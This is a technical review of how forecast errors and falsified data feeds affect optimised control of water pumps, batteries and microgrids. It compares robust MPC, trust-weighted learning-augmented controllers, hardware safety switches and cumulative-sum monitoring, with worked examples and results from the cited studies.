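Some schedules used a single forecast of demand and prices. Others used five scenarios and could change the pumping as actual demand became known. If the tank or the pumps left their critical operating range, a conventional fallback took over for the rest of the run. It ignored price changes and filled the tank overnight. It was also given the true demand in advance, which is a generous assumption.

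| Schedule | Average cost | Hours until first limit violation | Average continuous pump run (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fallback throughout | €6,595 | 34.5 | 15.1 |
| Simple forecast, single | €6,182 | 14.8 | 8.2 |
| Simple forecast, five scenarios | €6,233 | 21.1 | 7.2 |
| Better forecast, single | €6,110 | 20.9 | 8.4 |
| Better forecast, five scenarios | €6,102 | 29.0 | 8.3 |
| Perfect knowledge | €5,791 | 36.6 | 8.6 |

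With the better forecast, using scenarios instead of a single forecast delayed the first violation by eight hours but changed the cost by only €8.

Demand forecasts mattered more than price forecasts. When Kley-Holsteg used the true electricity prices in the table's last forecast-based schedule, its cost fell by only 0.4%, and the first violation still came after 29 hours. Using the true demand as well reduced the cost by about 5%, but that version also planned all 36 hours at once instead of in overlapping blocks, which may explain part of the reduction.

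Kley-Holsteg estimates that the best schedule cost about 9% less than the conventional one, saving €236,000 a year. The average costs in the results differ by less than 8%, so the estimate looks slightly high. Violations may also be more frequent in the simulation than in practice, because the simulated controller never replanned with updated forecasts.

Following prices roughly halved the time that pumps ran without a break, even though the optimiser included a €10 penalty for every pump start. Perfect forecasts barely lengthened the runs, so most of the extra switching came from following prices rather than from forecast errors.

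The controller also used the demand forecast to set the simulated tank's lower limit, reserving enough water for about an hour of unusually high demand with no pump running. If the forecast is too low, the tank drains more than planned, and the reserve that should protect against this is also too small. A fixed minimum, such as the 300 cubic metres in the earlier example, doesn't shrink with the forecast.

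### Keeping the tank away from its limits

Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, simulated the network of Randers, a Danish town of about 64,000 people. Tanks had to stay at least half-full to keep water for emergencies. All the controllers measured the tank levels and re-planned every hour, but they treated the limits differently:

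- Ordinary MPC assumed that its forecast and its model of the network were correct.
- MPC with a margin kept the planned level away from the limits by the largest error expected in one hour.
- Robust MPC planned in advance how the pumps would respond to errors, so that the tanks would stay within their limits for every error up to a set size.

The table gives the results over 100 simulated days, with demand errors of up to 10% of peak demand and additional errors in the network model.

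| Controller | Daily cost, random errors | Violations, random errors | Violations, errors mostly in the worst direction | Violations, constant worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MPC | €395 | 378 | 2,214 | 2,298 |
| MPC with a margin | €422 | 0 | 1,769 | 2,240 |
| Robust MPC | €457 | 0 | 17 | 2,068 |

Ordinary MPC still violated tank limits despite re-planning every hour, because the cheapest plan often runs a tank to its limit, where even a small error causes a violation. A simple margin prevented this for random errors and raised the cost by about 7%. Persistent errors in the worst direction were much harder to handle. When they were constant and at full size, the pumps lacked the capacity to correct them under any method.

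These numbers are weaker evidence about demand forecasts than they seem. Ordinary MPC had 391 violations under random errors in the network model alone, so adding demand errors didn't make that result worse. The two harder tests pushed one tank's level down and the other's up. In the Randers model, a wrong forecast of total demand moves both levels in the same direction, so it couldn't produce those opposite errors by itself.

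### A water plant and a factory with the same price forecast

A price forecast that is accurate enough for one electricity user can cost another money. In *Price Forecasting and Optimal Operation of Wholesale Customers*, Zareipour compared a municipal water plant with an industrial plant that had its own generators, using the Ontario electricity market. Ontario's prices were more volatile and harder to forecast than those of the neighbouring markets in the study.

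In a thesis, Zareipour planned each plant's next day from forecast prices and calculated an index of the economic impact of the forecast errors. Sensitivity to these errors varied significantly between customers, and forecasts accurate enough for one could cause another significant losses. *Economic Impact of Electricity Market Price Forecasting Errors* (Zareipour, Canizares and Bhattacharya, 2010) similarly compared the costs of two different industrial loads with their costs under schedules based on the actual prices.

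A price forecast error that is the same in every hour doesn't matter to a water plant that must pump a fixed amount, but it can matter to a factory with its own generator. Suppose the generator costs €70 per megawatt-hour to run, and grid electricity costs €60 per megawatt-hour in one hour and €80 in the next. The factory should buy power in the first hour and generate its own in the second. If the forecasts are €20 too high, at €80 and €100, the factory generates in both hours and pays €10 too much for every megawatt-hour in the first.

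### Falsified data

No one appears to have published a test that feeds false outside data, such as temperature, into a water-demand forecast and then runs the pumps on the resulting schedule. There is also little real experience to learn from. Cohen (2026) points out that studies of attack detection have relied on benchmark networks and simulated or synthetic data because no real-world records of water networks under attack exist.

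Homaei, González Morales and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of Digital Twins*, tested the forecasting step by making small changes to the temperature and consumption data that two neural networks used to predict demand in a Spanish water network. The tests were white-box, meaning the changes were chosen with knowledge of the models' internals. The average error rose from 24% to 33% for one model and from 25% to 36% for the other.

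Even the unaltered forecasts were less accurate than the one in the tank example, where demand exceeded the forecast by 15%. But an average error doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low, or whether the errors cancelled out over time, so the effect on a tank could be anything from negligible to serious.

In *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, Albustami and Taha (2025) falsified readings of customer demand and pump flow in a simulated benchmark water network, changing each by no more than 5% for about five hours. The cost of pumping over the whole day rose by 62.74%. The controller used the readings directly, without a demand forecast, and the electricity price was constant, so the extra cost came from running the pumps inefficiently. The optimiser could choose pump speeds close to zero, which utilities normally don't allow, so the increase may be smaller in practice.

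In another test, on a smaller network, random changes to the readings caused the controller to draw an extra 138 cubic metres from a tank in eight hours, more than three times the shortfall in the tank example. *Sequential false data injection cyberattacks* models false readings of pump flow and total demand that make a tank overflow or run empty in less than three hours.

False readings like these may be more dangerous than a false forecast alone because, as with the battery, re-planning works only if the measurements are correct.

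### Switches that work without the schedule

A float switch can stop a pump even if the forecast, the optimiser and the network connection have all failed. The float rises with the water and opens or closes an electrical contact, which engineers can wire directly to the pump's starter. Other local devices can do similar jobs:

| Protection | Action | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| High-level switch | Stops the filling pump | A shortage later |
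| Overflow pipe | Carries excess water away safely | Wasted water and electricity |
| Low-level switch | Starts a pump or sounds an alarm | A falling level if demand exceeds the pump's capacity |
| Low-pressure switch at the pump inlet | Stops the pump before it runs dry | Loss of supply from that pump |
| Motor overload relay | Stops an overloaded motor | Gradual wear |
| Restart timer | Makes the pump wait between starts | A delay when the town needs water |

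A low-level switch has to act before the tank reaches its minimum. In the tank example, if the switch starts a pump that delivers 80 cubic metres an hour while demand is 115, the tank still loses 35 an hour. A switch set at 300 cubic metres lets the tank drop below its limit immediately, but one set at 320 leaves about 302 in the tank at the end of the six hours. The switch can't make the electricity cheaper or recover water that the utility should have pumped the night before.

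Local switches can also wear out a pump if their start and stop levels are too close together. Suppose a pump delivers *P* cubic metres an hour and the tank holds *G* cubic metres between the two levels. With demand *D*, filling this gap takes *G*/(*P* − *D*) hours and emptying it takes *G*/*D*. The pump starts most often when demand is half its capacity, at

*P*/(4*G*) starts per hour

A pump that moves 150 cubic metres an hour can start almost four times an hour if there are 10 cubic metres between its start and stop levels. Widening that gap to 50 cubic metres reduces this to fewer than one start an hour.

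Level limits stored only in software offer weaker protection, because anyone who can change the control program can change them too. *Cyberattack Detection using Deep Generative Models with Variational Inference* (2018) simulates such changes. One could make a tank overflow, and another removed the gap between the levels for two pumps, which made them switch on and off rapidly. Albustami and Taha mention a real incident in early 2024, when hackers made a water tank overflow in Texas. A separately wired high-level switch can stop a pump in such a case if it has its own float and doesn't rely on the controller's level sensor.

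## Controllers that limit their trust in a forecast

A float switch acts only when a tank is already close to its limit. A controller can reduce its exposure to a bad forecast earlier by giving the forecast less weight in every decision. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (2021) develops this idea for the kind of battery controller that re-plans every hour. Li and colleagues, who wrote it, are a different group from the Li and colleagues who falsified a battery's five-day forecast.

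In a simple case, halving the forecast's weight cuts the extra cost from 23.6 to 2.6 units an hour when the forecast is four times too high, but adds 0.65 units an hour when the forecast is right. Keeping equipment within its limits still requires a safety margin, because the method limits only costs.

### Consistency and robustness

Li and colleagues compare a controller's cost with the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. If the controller's cost is 150 and the lowest is 100, the ratio is 1.5. The competitive ratio is the highest value this ratio can reach under any outside conditions, for a given size of forecast error.

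Consistency is the competitive ratio when every forecast is right. Robustness is an upper bound on that ratio that holds however wrong the forecasts are. A controller that follows its forecasts completely has a perfect consistency of 1, but its ratio can grow without limit as forecast errors grow. A controller that ignores forecasts has a fixed upper bound but gains nothing when they are good.

A crude rule does well on both measures. It follows the forecast until the total error passes a tiny threshold, then ignores forecasts permanently. But every real forecast contains some error, so a controller using this rule would stop using them almost immediately. Li and colleagues therefore wanted a method that also works for moderately accurate forecasts.

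### The control law

Their method multiplies the forecast by a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. For a battery with charge x, measured from half-full, that must serve demand S, the law is

u(t) = −K·x(t) + λ·M·[Ŝ(t) + F·Ŝ(t+1) + F²·Ŝ(t+2) + …]

- u(t) is how much the battery charges in hour t.
- −K·x(t) corrects the measured charge and doesn't use the forecast.
- Ŝ(t), Ŝ(t+1) and so on are the demand forecasts for this hour and later ones.
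- F is the share of a deviation that remains after one hour of correction, so distant hours count less.
- M converts forecast demand into charging.

The controller is ordinary MPC when λ = 1 and reacts only to the measured charge when λ = 0. K, M and F depend on how the battery responds and on the penalties set in its controller. If a unit of deviation and a unit of charging carry the same penalty, K and M are both 0.618 and F is 0.382.

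### Half trust and full trust

Suppose true demand is 1 unit every hour. The ideal controller charges 1 unit an hour and stays half-full, at a cost of 1 per hour. If the forecast is always 1 + e, the battery settles at the wrong level, and the extra cost per hour is

2.62 × ((1 − λ) − λe)²

The expression in the outer brackets is the gap between true demand and the demand the controller allows for. With half trust, for example, the controller treats a forecast of 4 as 2.

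| Trust λ | Forecast 1 (correct) | Forecast 4 (e = 3) | Forecast 0.5 (e = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 23.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Half trust costs less than full trust only when the forecast is more than a third too high. It is therefore worthwhile if the forecast is sometimes four times too high, but not if errors are small.

Li and colleagues prove a general bound for any fixed λ:

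competitive ratio ≤ 1 + 2H × the smaller of
(a) λ²E/OPT + (1 − λ)²/C
(b) 1/C + λ²W/OPT

OPT is the lowest possible cost, and H and C are fixed numbers for the system. E is the total squared forecast error, weighted by its effect on the controller's actions, and W is the same weighted total calculated from the forecasts instead of their errors. In (a), λ² reduces the effect of forecast errors, while (1 − λ)² reflects the performance lost by holding back when the forecast is right. Because (b) doesn't include the error, the ratio is bounded whenever the size of the forecasts is, however wrong they are.

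At half trust, a forecast of 31 would still add about 550 an hour to the battery's cost. An operator using a fixed λ therefore also needs to cap the forecast values the controller accepts. Only λ = 0 removes the dependence on the forecast, and the battery's cost would then be about 3.6 times the ideal over a long period, whatever the pattern of demand.

### Learning λ from past errors

An operator rarely knows in advance how wrong a forecast will be. The self-tuning version therefore calculates, at every step, which λ would have given the lowest extra cost so far, and uses it for the next action. When demand and forecasts are steady, this is close to

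λ = sum of (forecast × actual demand) ÷ sum of (forecast²)

With a forecast of 4 and a demand of 1, λ becomes 4/16 = 0.25. The controller then treats the forecast of 4 as 1, and the extra cost disappears. If the forecast is instead right on average but has random errors with a typical size of 3, no single multiplier can correct it. λ then settles at about 0.2, so the controller mostly ignores the forecast.

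Li and colleagues tested this on simulated electric-vehicle chargers, each with its own battery. The controller had to keep the batteries near a target level without knowing when the next car would arrive. In one test, cars needing 5 kilowatt-hours arrived about once every five time steps. Another used a real charging network's record for 1 November 2018. The researchers added random errors to the forecasts, repeated each test several times and reported the worst run.

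For a fixed λ, the competitive ratio rose in proportion to the weighted squared error. The self-tuning controller's ratio levelled off and came close to that of the best fixed λ for each error level. An operator could have chosen that λ only in hindsight. These results are encouraging, but the real data covered a single day and none of the errors were designed to do harm.

### Forecasts that are too low

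Reducing λ can increase the extra cost, as the last column of the table shows. When the forecast is half of true demand, lowering λ to 0.5 more than doubles the extra cost, because the controller then plans for only a quarter of that demand.

Self-tuning can't correct a demand forecast that is too low, which is the dangerous kind of error for a water tank or a power grid. If the forecast is 0.5 and demand is 1, the formula gives λ = 2, but the theory limits λ to between 0 and 1, so the controller keeps using the false forecast at full weight.

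The cause is the default. Lowering λ moves the forecast towards zero, and zero is a poor guess for a town's demand. An engineer can avoid this by measuring demand as a difference from its usual level, so that λ = 0 means a normal day. Li (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Control*, a later paper by the lead author of the 2021 study, builds this choice into the method. Its controller plans with

λ × forecast + (1 − λ) × default

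where the default can be any safe standard value. Up to a constant factor, the guaranteed extra cost then depends on the smaller of two totals, the forecast's error and the default's error, plus a cost of learning that becomes negligible per hour over a long run. A good default is therefore worth as much effort as a good forecast. For linear systems with squared penalties and a default of zero, Li also proved that no controller can improve on this kind of guarantee by more than a constant factor.

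### When a reliable feed goes wrong

The 2021 version uses every past hour to set λ, so a long good record slows its reaction. Suppose the battery's forecast is exactly right for 90 days and then jumps to four times true demand. After a day of false forecasts, λ has fallen only from 1 to about 0.89, and the extra cost is still about 17 an hour. λ takes around eleven days to reach 0.5, where the controller does no worse than one that ignores the forecast.

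In this example, halving λ takes about an eighth as long as the good period lasted, so after one good week it would take 21 hours. Someone who can falsify a feed would therefore do most damage by first leaving it accurate for a long time. A fault in a supplier's software after years of good service would have the same effect. The proof has a matching weakness, because its bound for the self-tuning version includes a term that grows with the square of how much demand and forecasts vary over time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not tight when this variation is high.

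The 2025 method adjusts λ step by step, using the most recent forecast that it can check in full. Li tested it on a simulated robot following a path, with 200 time steps and forecasts covering five steps. The forecasts were perfect except in the middle third of the run, when they contained large errors in two of every five steps. Ordinary MPC became unstable, while the new controller quickly reduced λ almost to zero and had the lowest total cost of the four controllers tested.

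A delay remains because a five-hour forecast can be fully checked only after five hours. With the settings from Li's test and a default of zero, λ in the battery example would stay at 1 for the first five hours of bad forecasts, no matter how long the forecasts had been good before, and then drop immediately to 0. During those hours the extra cost would climb towards 23.6 an hour. With 24-hour forecasts, the delay would be a day. A controller that loses trust this quickly can also regain it quickly, so a feed that alternates between good and bad periods could repeatedly lead it to rely on bad forecasts.

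### Peak charges and battery wear

Half trust works well for the battery because later actions can undo an earlier mistake, but it works much less well when a single mistake determines the bill. *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading* (Bibbens, Lechowicz et al., 2026) studies a buyer who needs a fixed amount of electricity by a deadline and pays both for the energy and for the largest amount bought in any one period.

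Suppose a factory needs 24 megawatt-hours over 24 hours and pays €100 for each megawatt of its peak. A cautious plan buys 1 megawatt-hour every hour, for a peak charge of €100. A false price forecast makes one hour look almost free, so the forecast-based plan buys all the electricity in that hour, for a peak charge of €2,400. Averaging the two plans gives a peak of 12.5 megawatts and a charge of €1,250. Halving the trust in the forecast only roughly halved the peak charge, whereas it cut the battery's extra cost by a factor of nine.

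Bibbens and colleagues proved that, with simple blending, the worst-case ratio can grow in proportion to the number of periods. Their alternative sets a budget for the advice. In a parallel calculation, the controller follows the forecast-based plan only while that plan's total cost, including its peak charge, stays within the budget. It then buys the larger of the amounts from this calculation and the cautious plan, up to a cap. If the factory's budget were €300 and the energy itself cost nothing, the advice could cause a peak of at most 3 megawatts.

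With day-ahead prices as advice, these methods came within about 20% of the lowest possible cost on average in four US grid regions. The tests used ordinary historical prices, so the evidence for protection against false advice is the proof. The proof also shows that, beyond a certain point, an algorithm can get closer to the lowest possible cost with good advice only if its guarantee with bad advice is weaker.

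Battery wear is another loss that no later action can reverse. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen (2026), in *Robust and learning-augmented algorithms for degradation-aware battery optimization*, treat a battery's life as a fixed stock of wear to spend over several years. Each day the controller chooses the plan with the highest value of

revenue − μ × wear

where μ is the future income that the owner gives up for each unit of wear. That depends on electricity prices years ahead, which nobody can forecast well. A cautious estimate of μ starts from the battery's past revenue per unit of wear, and a forecast supplies another estimate.

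The algorithm moves as far towards the cautious estimate as it can while guaranteeing that total revenue stays within a chosen factor of what following the forecast alone would have earned. With a factor of 1.05, the owner earns at least 95% of that amount. This reverses the usual approach, because the owner sets how much revenue caution may cost and the algorithm provides as much protection as that limit allows.

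The guarantee relies on a minimum revenue for each unit of wear, but on a day with flat prices a battery may age without earning anything. Umenberger and Osguthorpe Rasmussen note that if this minimum is zero, the algorithm essentially has to follow the advice. They leave tests with realistic prices and battery models to future work.

### Limits that trust alone doesn't protect

The 2021 theory has no hard constraints. It penalises a battery for moving away from half-full, but the charge can take any value. With full trust in a forecast of 4, the battery in the example settles 4.9 units above half-full. If the battery can hold only 3 units above half-full, the formula gives a charge it can't reach.

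Li's 2025 method does include limits, and the paper proves that the controller can always find a plan that respects them. But the proof depends on the demanding assumption that any action that respects the limits under one possible value of the outside data also respects them under every other.

The tank in the earlier pumping example does not meet this condition. If a schedule leaves the tank at exactly its 300-cubic-metre minimum when demand matches the forecast, higher demand will take it below the minimum. The condition can hold only if the planner already stays far enough from the limit.

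### Keeping a margin from every limit

The simple margin and robust MPC from the Danish pumping simulation both provide that distance. With the simple margin, the optimiser requires

planned level ≥ minimum + margin

and does the same below the maximum. The margin has to cover the largest deviation that forecast errors could cause before the controller can correct them.

For the battery above, 38.2% of any deviation remains after an hour of correction. If a new error of up to 1 unit arrives every hour, the deviation can reach at most

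1 + 0.382 + 0.146 + … = 1.62 units

so a margin of 1.62 is enough for any length of time. A battery that follows a fixed plan for 24 hours would need a margin of 24 units by the end of the day. Frequent re-planning therefore makes margins affordable, provided the inverter has enough spare power to make the corrections.

The optimiser can also work out the margin itself by planning for several possible futures at once. The controller in *Microgrid Operation Control with Adaptable Droop Gains* (2025) plans only for the two ends of a forecast range. In this model, a plan that stays within the limits at both ends also does so for every value in between, because the effect of more sun or more demand on the grid never changes direction.

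Other controllers use a tree of scenarios that branches at each time step, with one set of actions for each branch. Three possibilities at each of 24 steps would give about 282 billion final branches, so designers normally stop branching after the first few steps.

Adversarial training has a similar aim for learned controllers. However, in *Taming the Adversary*, a study of simulated pendulums, Lee and Lee (2026) warn that an unrestrained adversary can ruin normal performance.

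### Three microgrids with too much power

In *Resilient Model Predictive Control of Distributed Systems Under Attack*, Braun, Albrecht and Lucia (2023) simulated three connected microgrids, each with a generator, a battery and a link to the main grid. The controllers planned six hours ahead and re-planned every 15 minutes for two days. In one microgrid, an attacker made the generator produce 10 kilowatts more than its controller had ordered.

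The battery had to absorb the surplus. With ordinary MPC, it was full after about five hours, and the controller then broke its upper limit in 171 of the 192 steps. The robust version kept the battery within its limits throughout.

In a second test, the researchers added random changes in renewable output, so the total disturbance ranged from −11.3 to 42.9 kilowatts. Ordinary MPC failed in 113 steps and the robust version in none.

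| Test | Failed steps, ordinary | Failed steps, robust | Cost, ordinary | Cost, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant extra 10 kW | 171 | 0 | 23,000 | −5,200 (a profit) |
| Extra 10 kW plus random changes | 113 | 0 | 32,000 | 3,100 |

The attack altered the generator's output, not a data feed. An unexpected 10 kilowatts of generation affects the battery in the same way as demand 10 kilowatts below forecast, so the result is still relevant. But the study didn't test whether the method would detect a false forecast.

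The comparison also overstates what margins can do by themselves. At every step, the robust controller estimated the size of the disturbance from its measurements, and in the first test its estimate of 9.9989 kilowatts was almost exactly right. It planned for the average of its past estimates and for values one standard deviation above and below. The ordinary controller did not estimate the extra power, so it repeated the same mistake every 15 minutes. Subtracting the estimated 10 kilowatts from the ordinary controller's plan might have prevented most of the failures without any margin.

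The simulated setup was also strict. Braun and colleagues point out that sending the surplus to the main grid whenever necessary would have avoided the violations, though this could be expensive. They give no formal guarantee for the robust version. It stayed within the limits in the second test even though some disturbances fell outside the range it was set up to handle.

### What margins cost on a normal day

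A margin costs money every day, even when every forecast is right. A 10-megawatt-hour battery that keeps 1 megawatt-hour of capacity empty and 1 megawatt-hour of charge in reserve can trade only 8. If it would otherwise make one full cycle a day, it gives up about a fifth of its trading income.

Measured costs can be lower than that. In the Danish pumping simulation, robust MPC raised daily costs by about 16% under random errors, compared with 7% for the simple margin.

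A margin can pay for itself when forecast errors are expensive, as the battery's spare charge did in *Baseline-improved Economic Model Predictive Control for Optimal Microgrid Dispatch*. Demand charges accounted for nearly all the difference between the yearly bills with perfect and imperfect forecasts. The standard controller that performed best under imperfect forecasts discharged the battery through every peak-price period, regardless of the forecast.

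How cautious a controller is also depends on what it minimises. Planning for the lowest worst-case cost can be wasteful on all the other days. Minimum-regret planning instead looks at how much each choice could cost compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a microgrid must decide whether to keep a generator running:

| Choice | Cost if demand is low | Cost if demand is high | Largest regret |
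|---|---|---|---|
| Generator on | €60 | €100 | €40 |
| Generator off | €20 | €110 | €10 |

A worst-case planner keeps the generator on because that limits the worst-case cost to €100 instead of €110. A minimum-regret planner turns it off, which costs €10 more on a bad day but saves €40 on a good one. *Saturation-aware robust optimal operation control of microgrids based on minimum-regret optimization* (2025) tested a minimum-regret controller in simulation. The controller's cost was close to that of one with perfect foresight in every scenario, and lower than a worst-case controller's in all scenarios except the worst.

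## What operators can monitor and what official guidance asks

A safety margin can absorb a wrong forecast without anyone learning that the forecast was wrong. Operators still need to find out, because a margin covers errors only up to a certain size and somebody has to repair the feed. They can look for trouble in four places:

| Place | What to check | What this catches | What this misses |
|---|---|---|---|
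| Feed | Source, physical plausibility, rate of change, second supplier | Old, impossible or isolated values | Small, plausible errors and errors that both suppliers share |
| Forecast | Errors once actual values arrive | Persistent errors | Errors that do their damage before the actual values arrive |
| Controller | Reversed actions, closeness to limits, actuator starts | Strain on equipment, whatever the cause | Bad trades within normal limits, and false measurements |
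| Outcome | Cost, and a comparison with an independent forecast | Errors that change decisions | Harm that costs little, and errors in both forecasts |

### Checks before the controller uses the data

The simplest check on a feed is how old its data is. A controller that expects new weather forecasts at 05:45 and 11:45 can raise an alarm if the 11:45 forecast hasn't arrived by 12:15. It should check when the supplier issued the forecast, not when the file arrived, because a faulty server can resend yesterday's file on schedule.

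Operators can catch gross errors by checking data against physical limits. A comparison with the wind farm's installed capacity would have exposed the error in the forecast behind Kinect's false bid in Finland. But the limits must leave room for record weather, so these checks can't catch a temperature that is wrong by 2°C.

A limit on the rate of change can be tighter. The suspicious reading at Charles de Gaulle Airport rose by 4°C in twelve minutes, a rate of 20°C an hour. Weather fronts can also change the temperature quickly, so flagging such a reading for comparison with nearby stations is safer than deleting it. Adding 2°C to every hour of a forecast leaves nearly all the hourly changes intact, so a rate limit may miss it. The operator could still notice a jump from the previous forecast for the same hours, although genuine revisions also cause jumps.

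A second supplier helps most when its errors have different causes. If both suppliers' errors typically have size *s* and their correlation is ρ, the two forecasts typically differ by

*s* × √(2(1 − ρ))

With *s* = 2°C, the typical difference is 2.8°C if the errors are unrelated and 1.3°C if their correlation is 0.8. The smaller difference makes a change to one feed easier to see, but the suppliers then share most of their errors, which the comparison can't reveal. For example, two companies that repackage the same weather model would give identical forecasts even when the model was badly wrong.

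A single auction sets the day-ahead electricity price, so operators have no second source to check it against. The closest substitute is the price in later trading, which in the Finnish case showed that a genuine day-ahead price was misleading.

### Adding up small errors

An alarm for large individual errors misses the small, persistent ones that drain a tank or leave a battery short of charge. The cumulative-sum test adds errors up over time:

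g(t) = max(0, g(t−1) + r(t)/s − k)

- g(t) is the running total after hour t, starting from zero.
- r(t) is the error in that hour, here actual demand minus forecast demand.
- s is the typical size of the error (its standard deviation) when the feed works properly.
- k is an allowance that the test subtracts every hour, so that ordinary errors don't build up.
- h is the alarm threshold. The alarm goes off when g(t) exceeds h.

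The "max" stops the total from falling below zero. Without it, a month of forecasts that were too high would build up a large negative total and delay the alarm if the forecasts then became too low. The operator runs the test twice, once with r(t) and once with −r(t), to catch errors of either sign.

Dziho (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a presentation for the regional grid-reliability body Texas RE, gives realistic numbers. A demonstration model there predicts hourly demand on the main Texas grid with a typical error (root mean square) of 670 megawatts, about 1% of peak demand. With s = 670, k = 0.5 and h = 4, five hypothetical hours might look like this:

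| Hour | Actual minus forecast | r/s | Total for forecasts too low | Total for forecasts too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −536 MW | −0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | +1,005 MW | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | +1,340 MW | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 4 | +670 MW | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | +1,206 MW | 1.8 | 4.3 | 0 |

The alarm goes off in hour 5. An alarm for single errors above three times s, or 2,010 megawatts, would have stayed silent throughout.

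Dziho also gives the model's average absolute error, 480 megawatts. Using that figure as s would inflate every ratio by 40% and cause many more false alarms.

An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. Dziho's model uses no weather data, so a sudden cold spell could set off an alarm even if every feed was correct.

### The price of a quick alarm

A common choice for k is half the persistent error that the operator wants to catch, measured in units of s. The threshold h then sets the balance between speed and false alarms. For the Texas example with k = 0.5, the averages are roughly:

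| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a persistent error of 670 MW | Time to detect a persistent error of 335 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 days | 8 hours | 27 hours |
| 5 | 19 days | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 8 | 13 months | 16 hours | 84 hours |

CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to know how many false alarms they get for each real fault. With h = 5, this test gives about 19 false alarms a year. If the feed has one real fault a year, about one alarm in twenty is genuine, and staff may soon stop taking the alarms seriously. With h = 8, about half the alarms are genuine, but detecting an error of 670 megawatts takes six hours longer.

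These averages assume that each hour's random error is independent of the last. Real forecast errors tend to persist, so false alarms would be more frequent than the table shows. An operator can set h more reliably by replaying a year of good records and counting the alarms.

The value of s should also come from records that someone has checked. If software keeps updating s from recent errors, a slowly growing error raises s, which makes the error harder to detect.

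### Too late for the day-ahead decision

Suppose that at noon on Monday a company buys its power for Tuesday, using a demand forecast that is too low by s in every hour. The first actual demand figure arrives after 1 a.m. on Tuesday. With h = 4, the alarm goes off at about 8 a.m., about 20 hours after the purchase.

The company can still correct its bid for Wednesday and buy some of Tuesday's missing power in later trading. A grid operator in the same position could start fast hydroelectric or gas turbines before the evening peak, but not a power station that needs a day's notice. If actual demand figures take a day to arrive, the warning also comes too late for Wednesday's bid.

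Some errors end before the test can detect them. A false forecast for a single evening hour might lead a battery to sell at the wrong time but add too little to g(t) to trigger an alarm. Day-ahead decisions therefore need checks that work before the actual values exist, such as comparing the forecast with one from a second supplier.

### Equal errors with unequal costs

An accuracy alarm based only on the overall size of forecast errors can miss large differences in the cost they add, even if it responds promptly. For the two-hour battery plan described by the matrix Ψ, two errors of the same overall size can differ about 18-fold in added cost.

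Operators can fix this by weighting each error by its effect on the controller. Once the actual values are known, the operator computes the extra cost, **e**ᵀΨ**e**, where **e** is the list of errors, and sets the alarm on that.

But the matrix has to describe the controller as it actually runs. The original one assumes that the battery carries out its whole plan without another look. If the controller measures the charge after the first hour and plans again, the correct matrix for the same battery is

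[0.9, 0.3; 0.3, 0.6]

and the costliest error adds only about 2.6 times as much as the mildest of the same size. The following comparison shows why the difference matters:

| Forecast error, hours 1 and 2 | Squared size | Extra cost, plan never revised | Extra cost, controller re-plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| +2, −2 | 8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The smaller error costs more under the fixed plan, so an alarm based on accuracy would rank the two errors in the wrong order. The larger error costs more for the controller that re-plans, so an operator who used the fixed-plan matrix for that controller would also rank them wrongly.

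Over 120 hours, the fixed-plan calculation overstates the cost of the worst error by a factor of more than 2,000 if the controller re-plans every hour.

Most real controllers have limits, switches or neural networks that no single matrix describes. The operator can instead change one hour of a forecast in a simulator, let the controller re-plan as usual and record how the cost changes. The change should be about as large as the errors that the alarm needs to catch. A tiny change may have no effect if the controller switches its decision only beyond some threshold.

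A weighted alarm works best alongside an ordinary accuracy alarm. An error that is harmless to this week's plan may still be the first sign of a broken feed, and the weights change whenever the owner changes the equipment or the tariff.

### Watching what the equipment does

The controller's behaviour can reveal a problem that checks on the forecast missed. Reversed actions are more informative than the number of changed commands, as the simulated house battery showed. If a battery charges when it would normally discharge, the operator should check the controller's inputs, though a real change in the market can also cause this.

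Closeness to a limit works better as a time than as a level. The tank in the earlier pumping example must never hold less than 300 cubic metres. Two hours into the expensive period it holds 720, which looks comfortable. At the actual demand of 115 cubic metres an hour, however, it will reach the limit in

(720 − 300) ÷ 115 ≈ 3.7 hours

and cheap electricity is still four hours away. An alarm that compares those two times goes off more than three hours before the water reaches the limit. An alarm on the level alone, set at 320, would leave about ten minutes.

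Operators can count actuator starts to spot wear that they would miss by checking commands one at a time. A pump that normally starts six times a day and now starts fifteen times deserves attention even if it has never exceeded its hourly limit. Operators should compare days with similar prices, because a controller that follows prices causes extra starts even when its forecasts are perfect.

All these checks rely on correct measurements. If the tank's level sensor is wrong, the calculated time remaining is wrong too, so an important limit needs a second sensor.

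### Why a cost alarm is not enough

In the New Zealand house simulation, worse forecasts made the rooms uncomfortable far more often but hardly changed the bill. In Finland, controllers added to a surge in demand while earning money for their owners, so an alarm that tracked only cost would not have gone off.

Cost is also a noisy measure, because ordinary shifts in the weather or the market might change the simulated aluminium smelter's monthly bill far more than the subtly altered price forecast did.

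Running the same controller on an independent forecast removes much of that noise. The second run sends no commands to the equipment and shows what the controller would have done with other data. The difference in cost between the two runs comes from the forecasts rather than from the weather or the general level of prices.

It can also give a warning before the decision. Take the plant that must use 2 megawatt-hours over two hours. Its main supplier forecasts prices of €65 and €55, and an independent one forecasts €42 and €78. Before the auction closes, the operator can calculate:

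| Plan (MWh) | Bill if the main forecast is right | Bill if the independent forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, then 1.5 (from the main forecast) | €115 | €138 |
| 1.5, then 0.5 (from the independent forecast) | €125 | €102 |
| 1, then 1 (steady) | €120 | €120 |

Following the main forecast could cost €36 more than following the independent one, while following the independent one could cost at most €10 extra. If nobody can establish which supplier is right, the independent plan risks less extra cost. If two forecasts differed just as much but led to the same plan, operators would not need to choose between them urgently.

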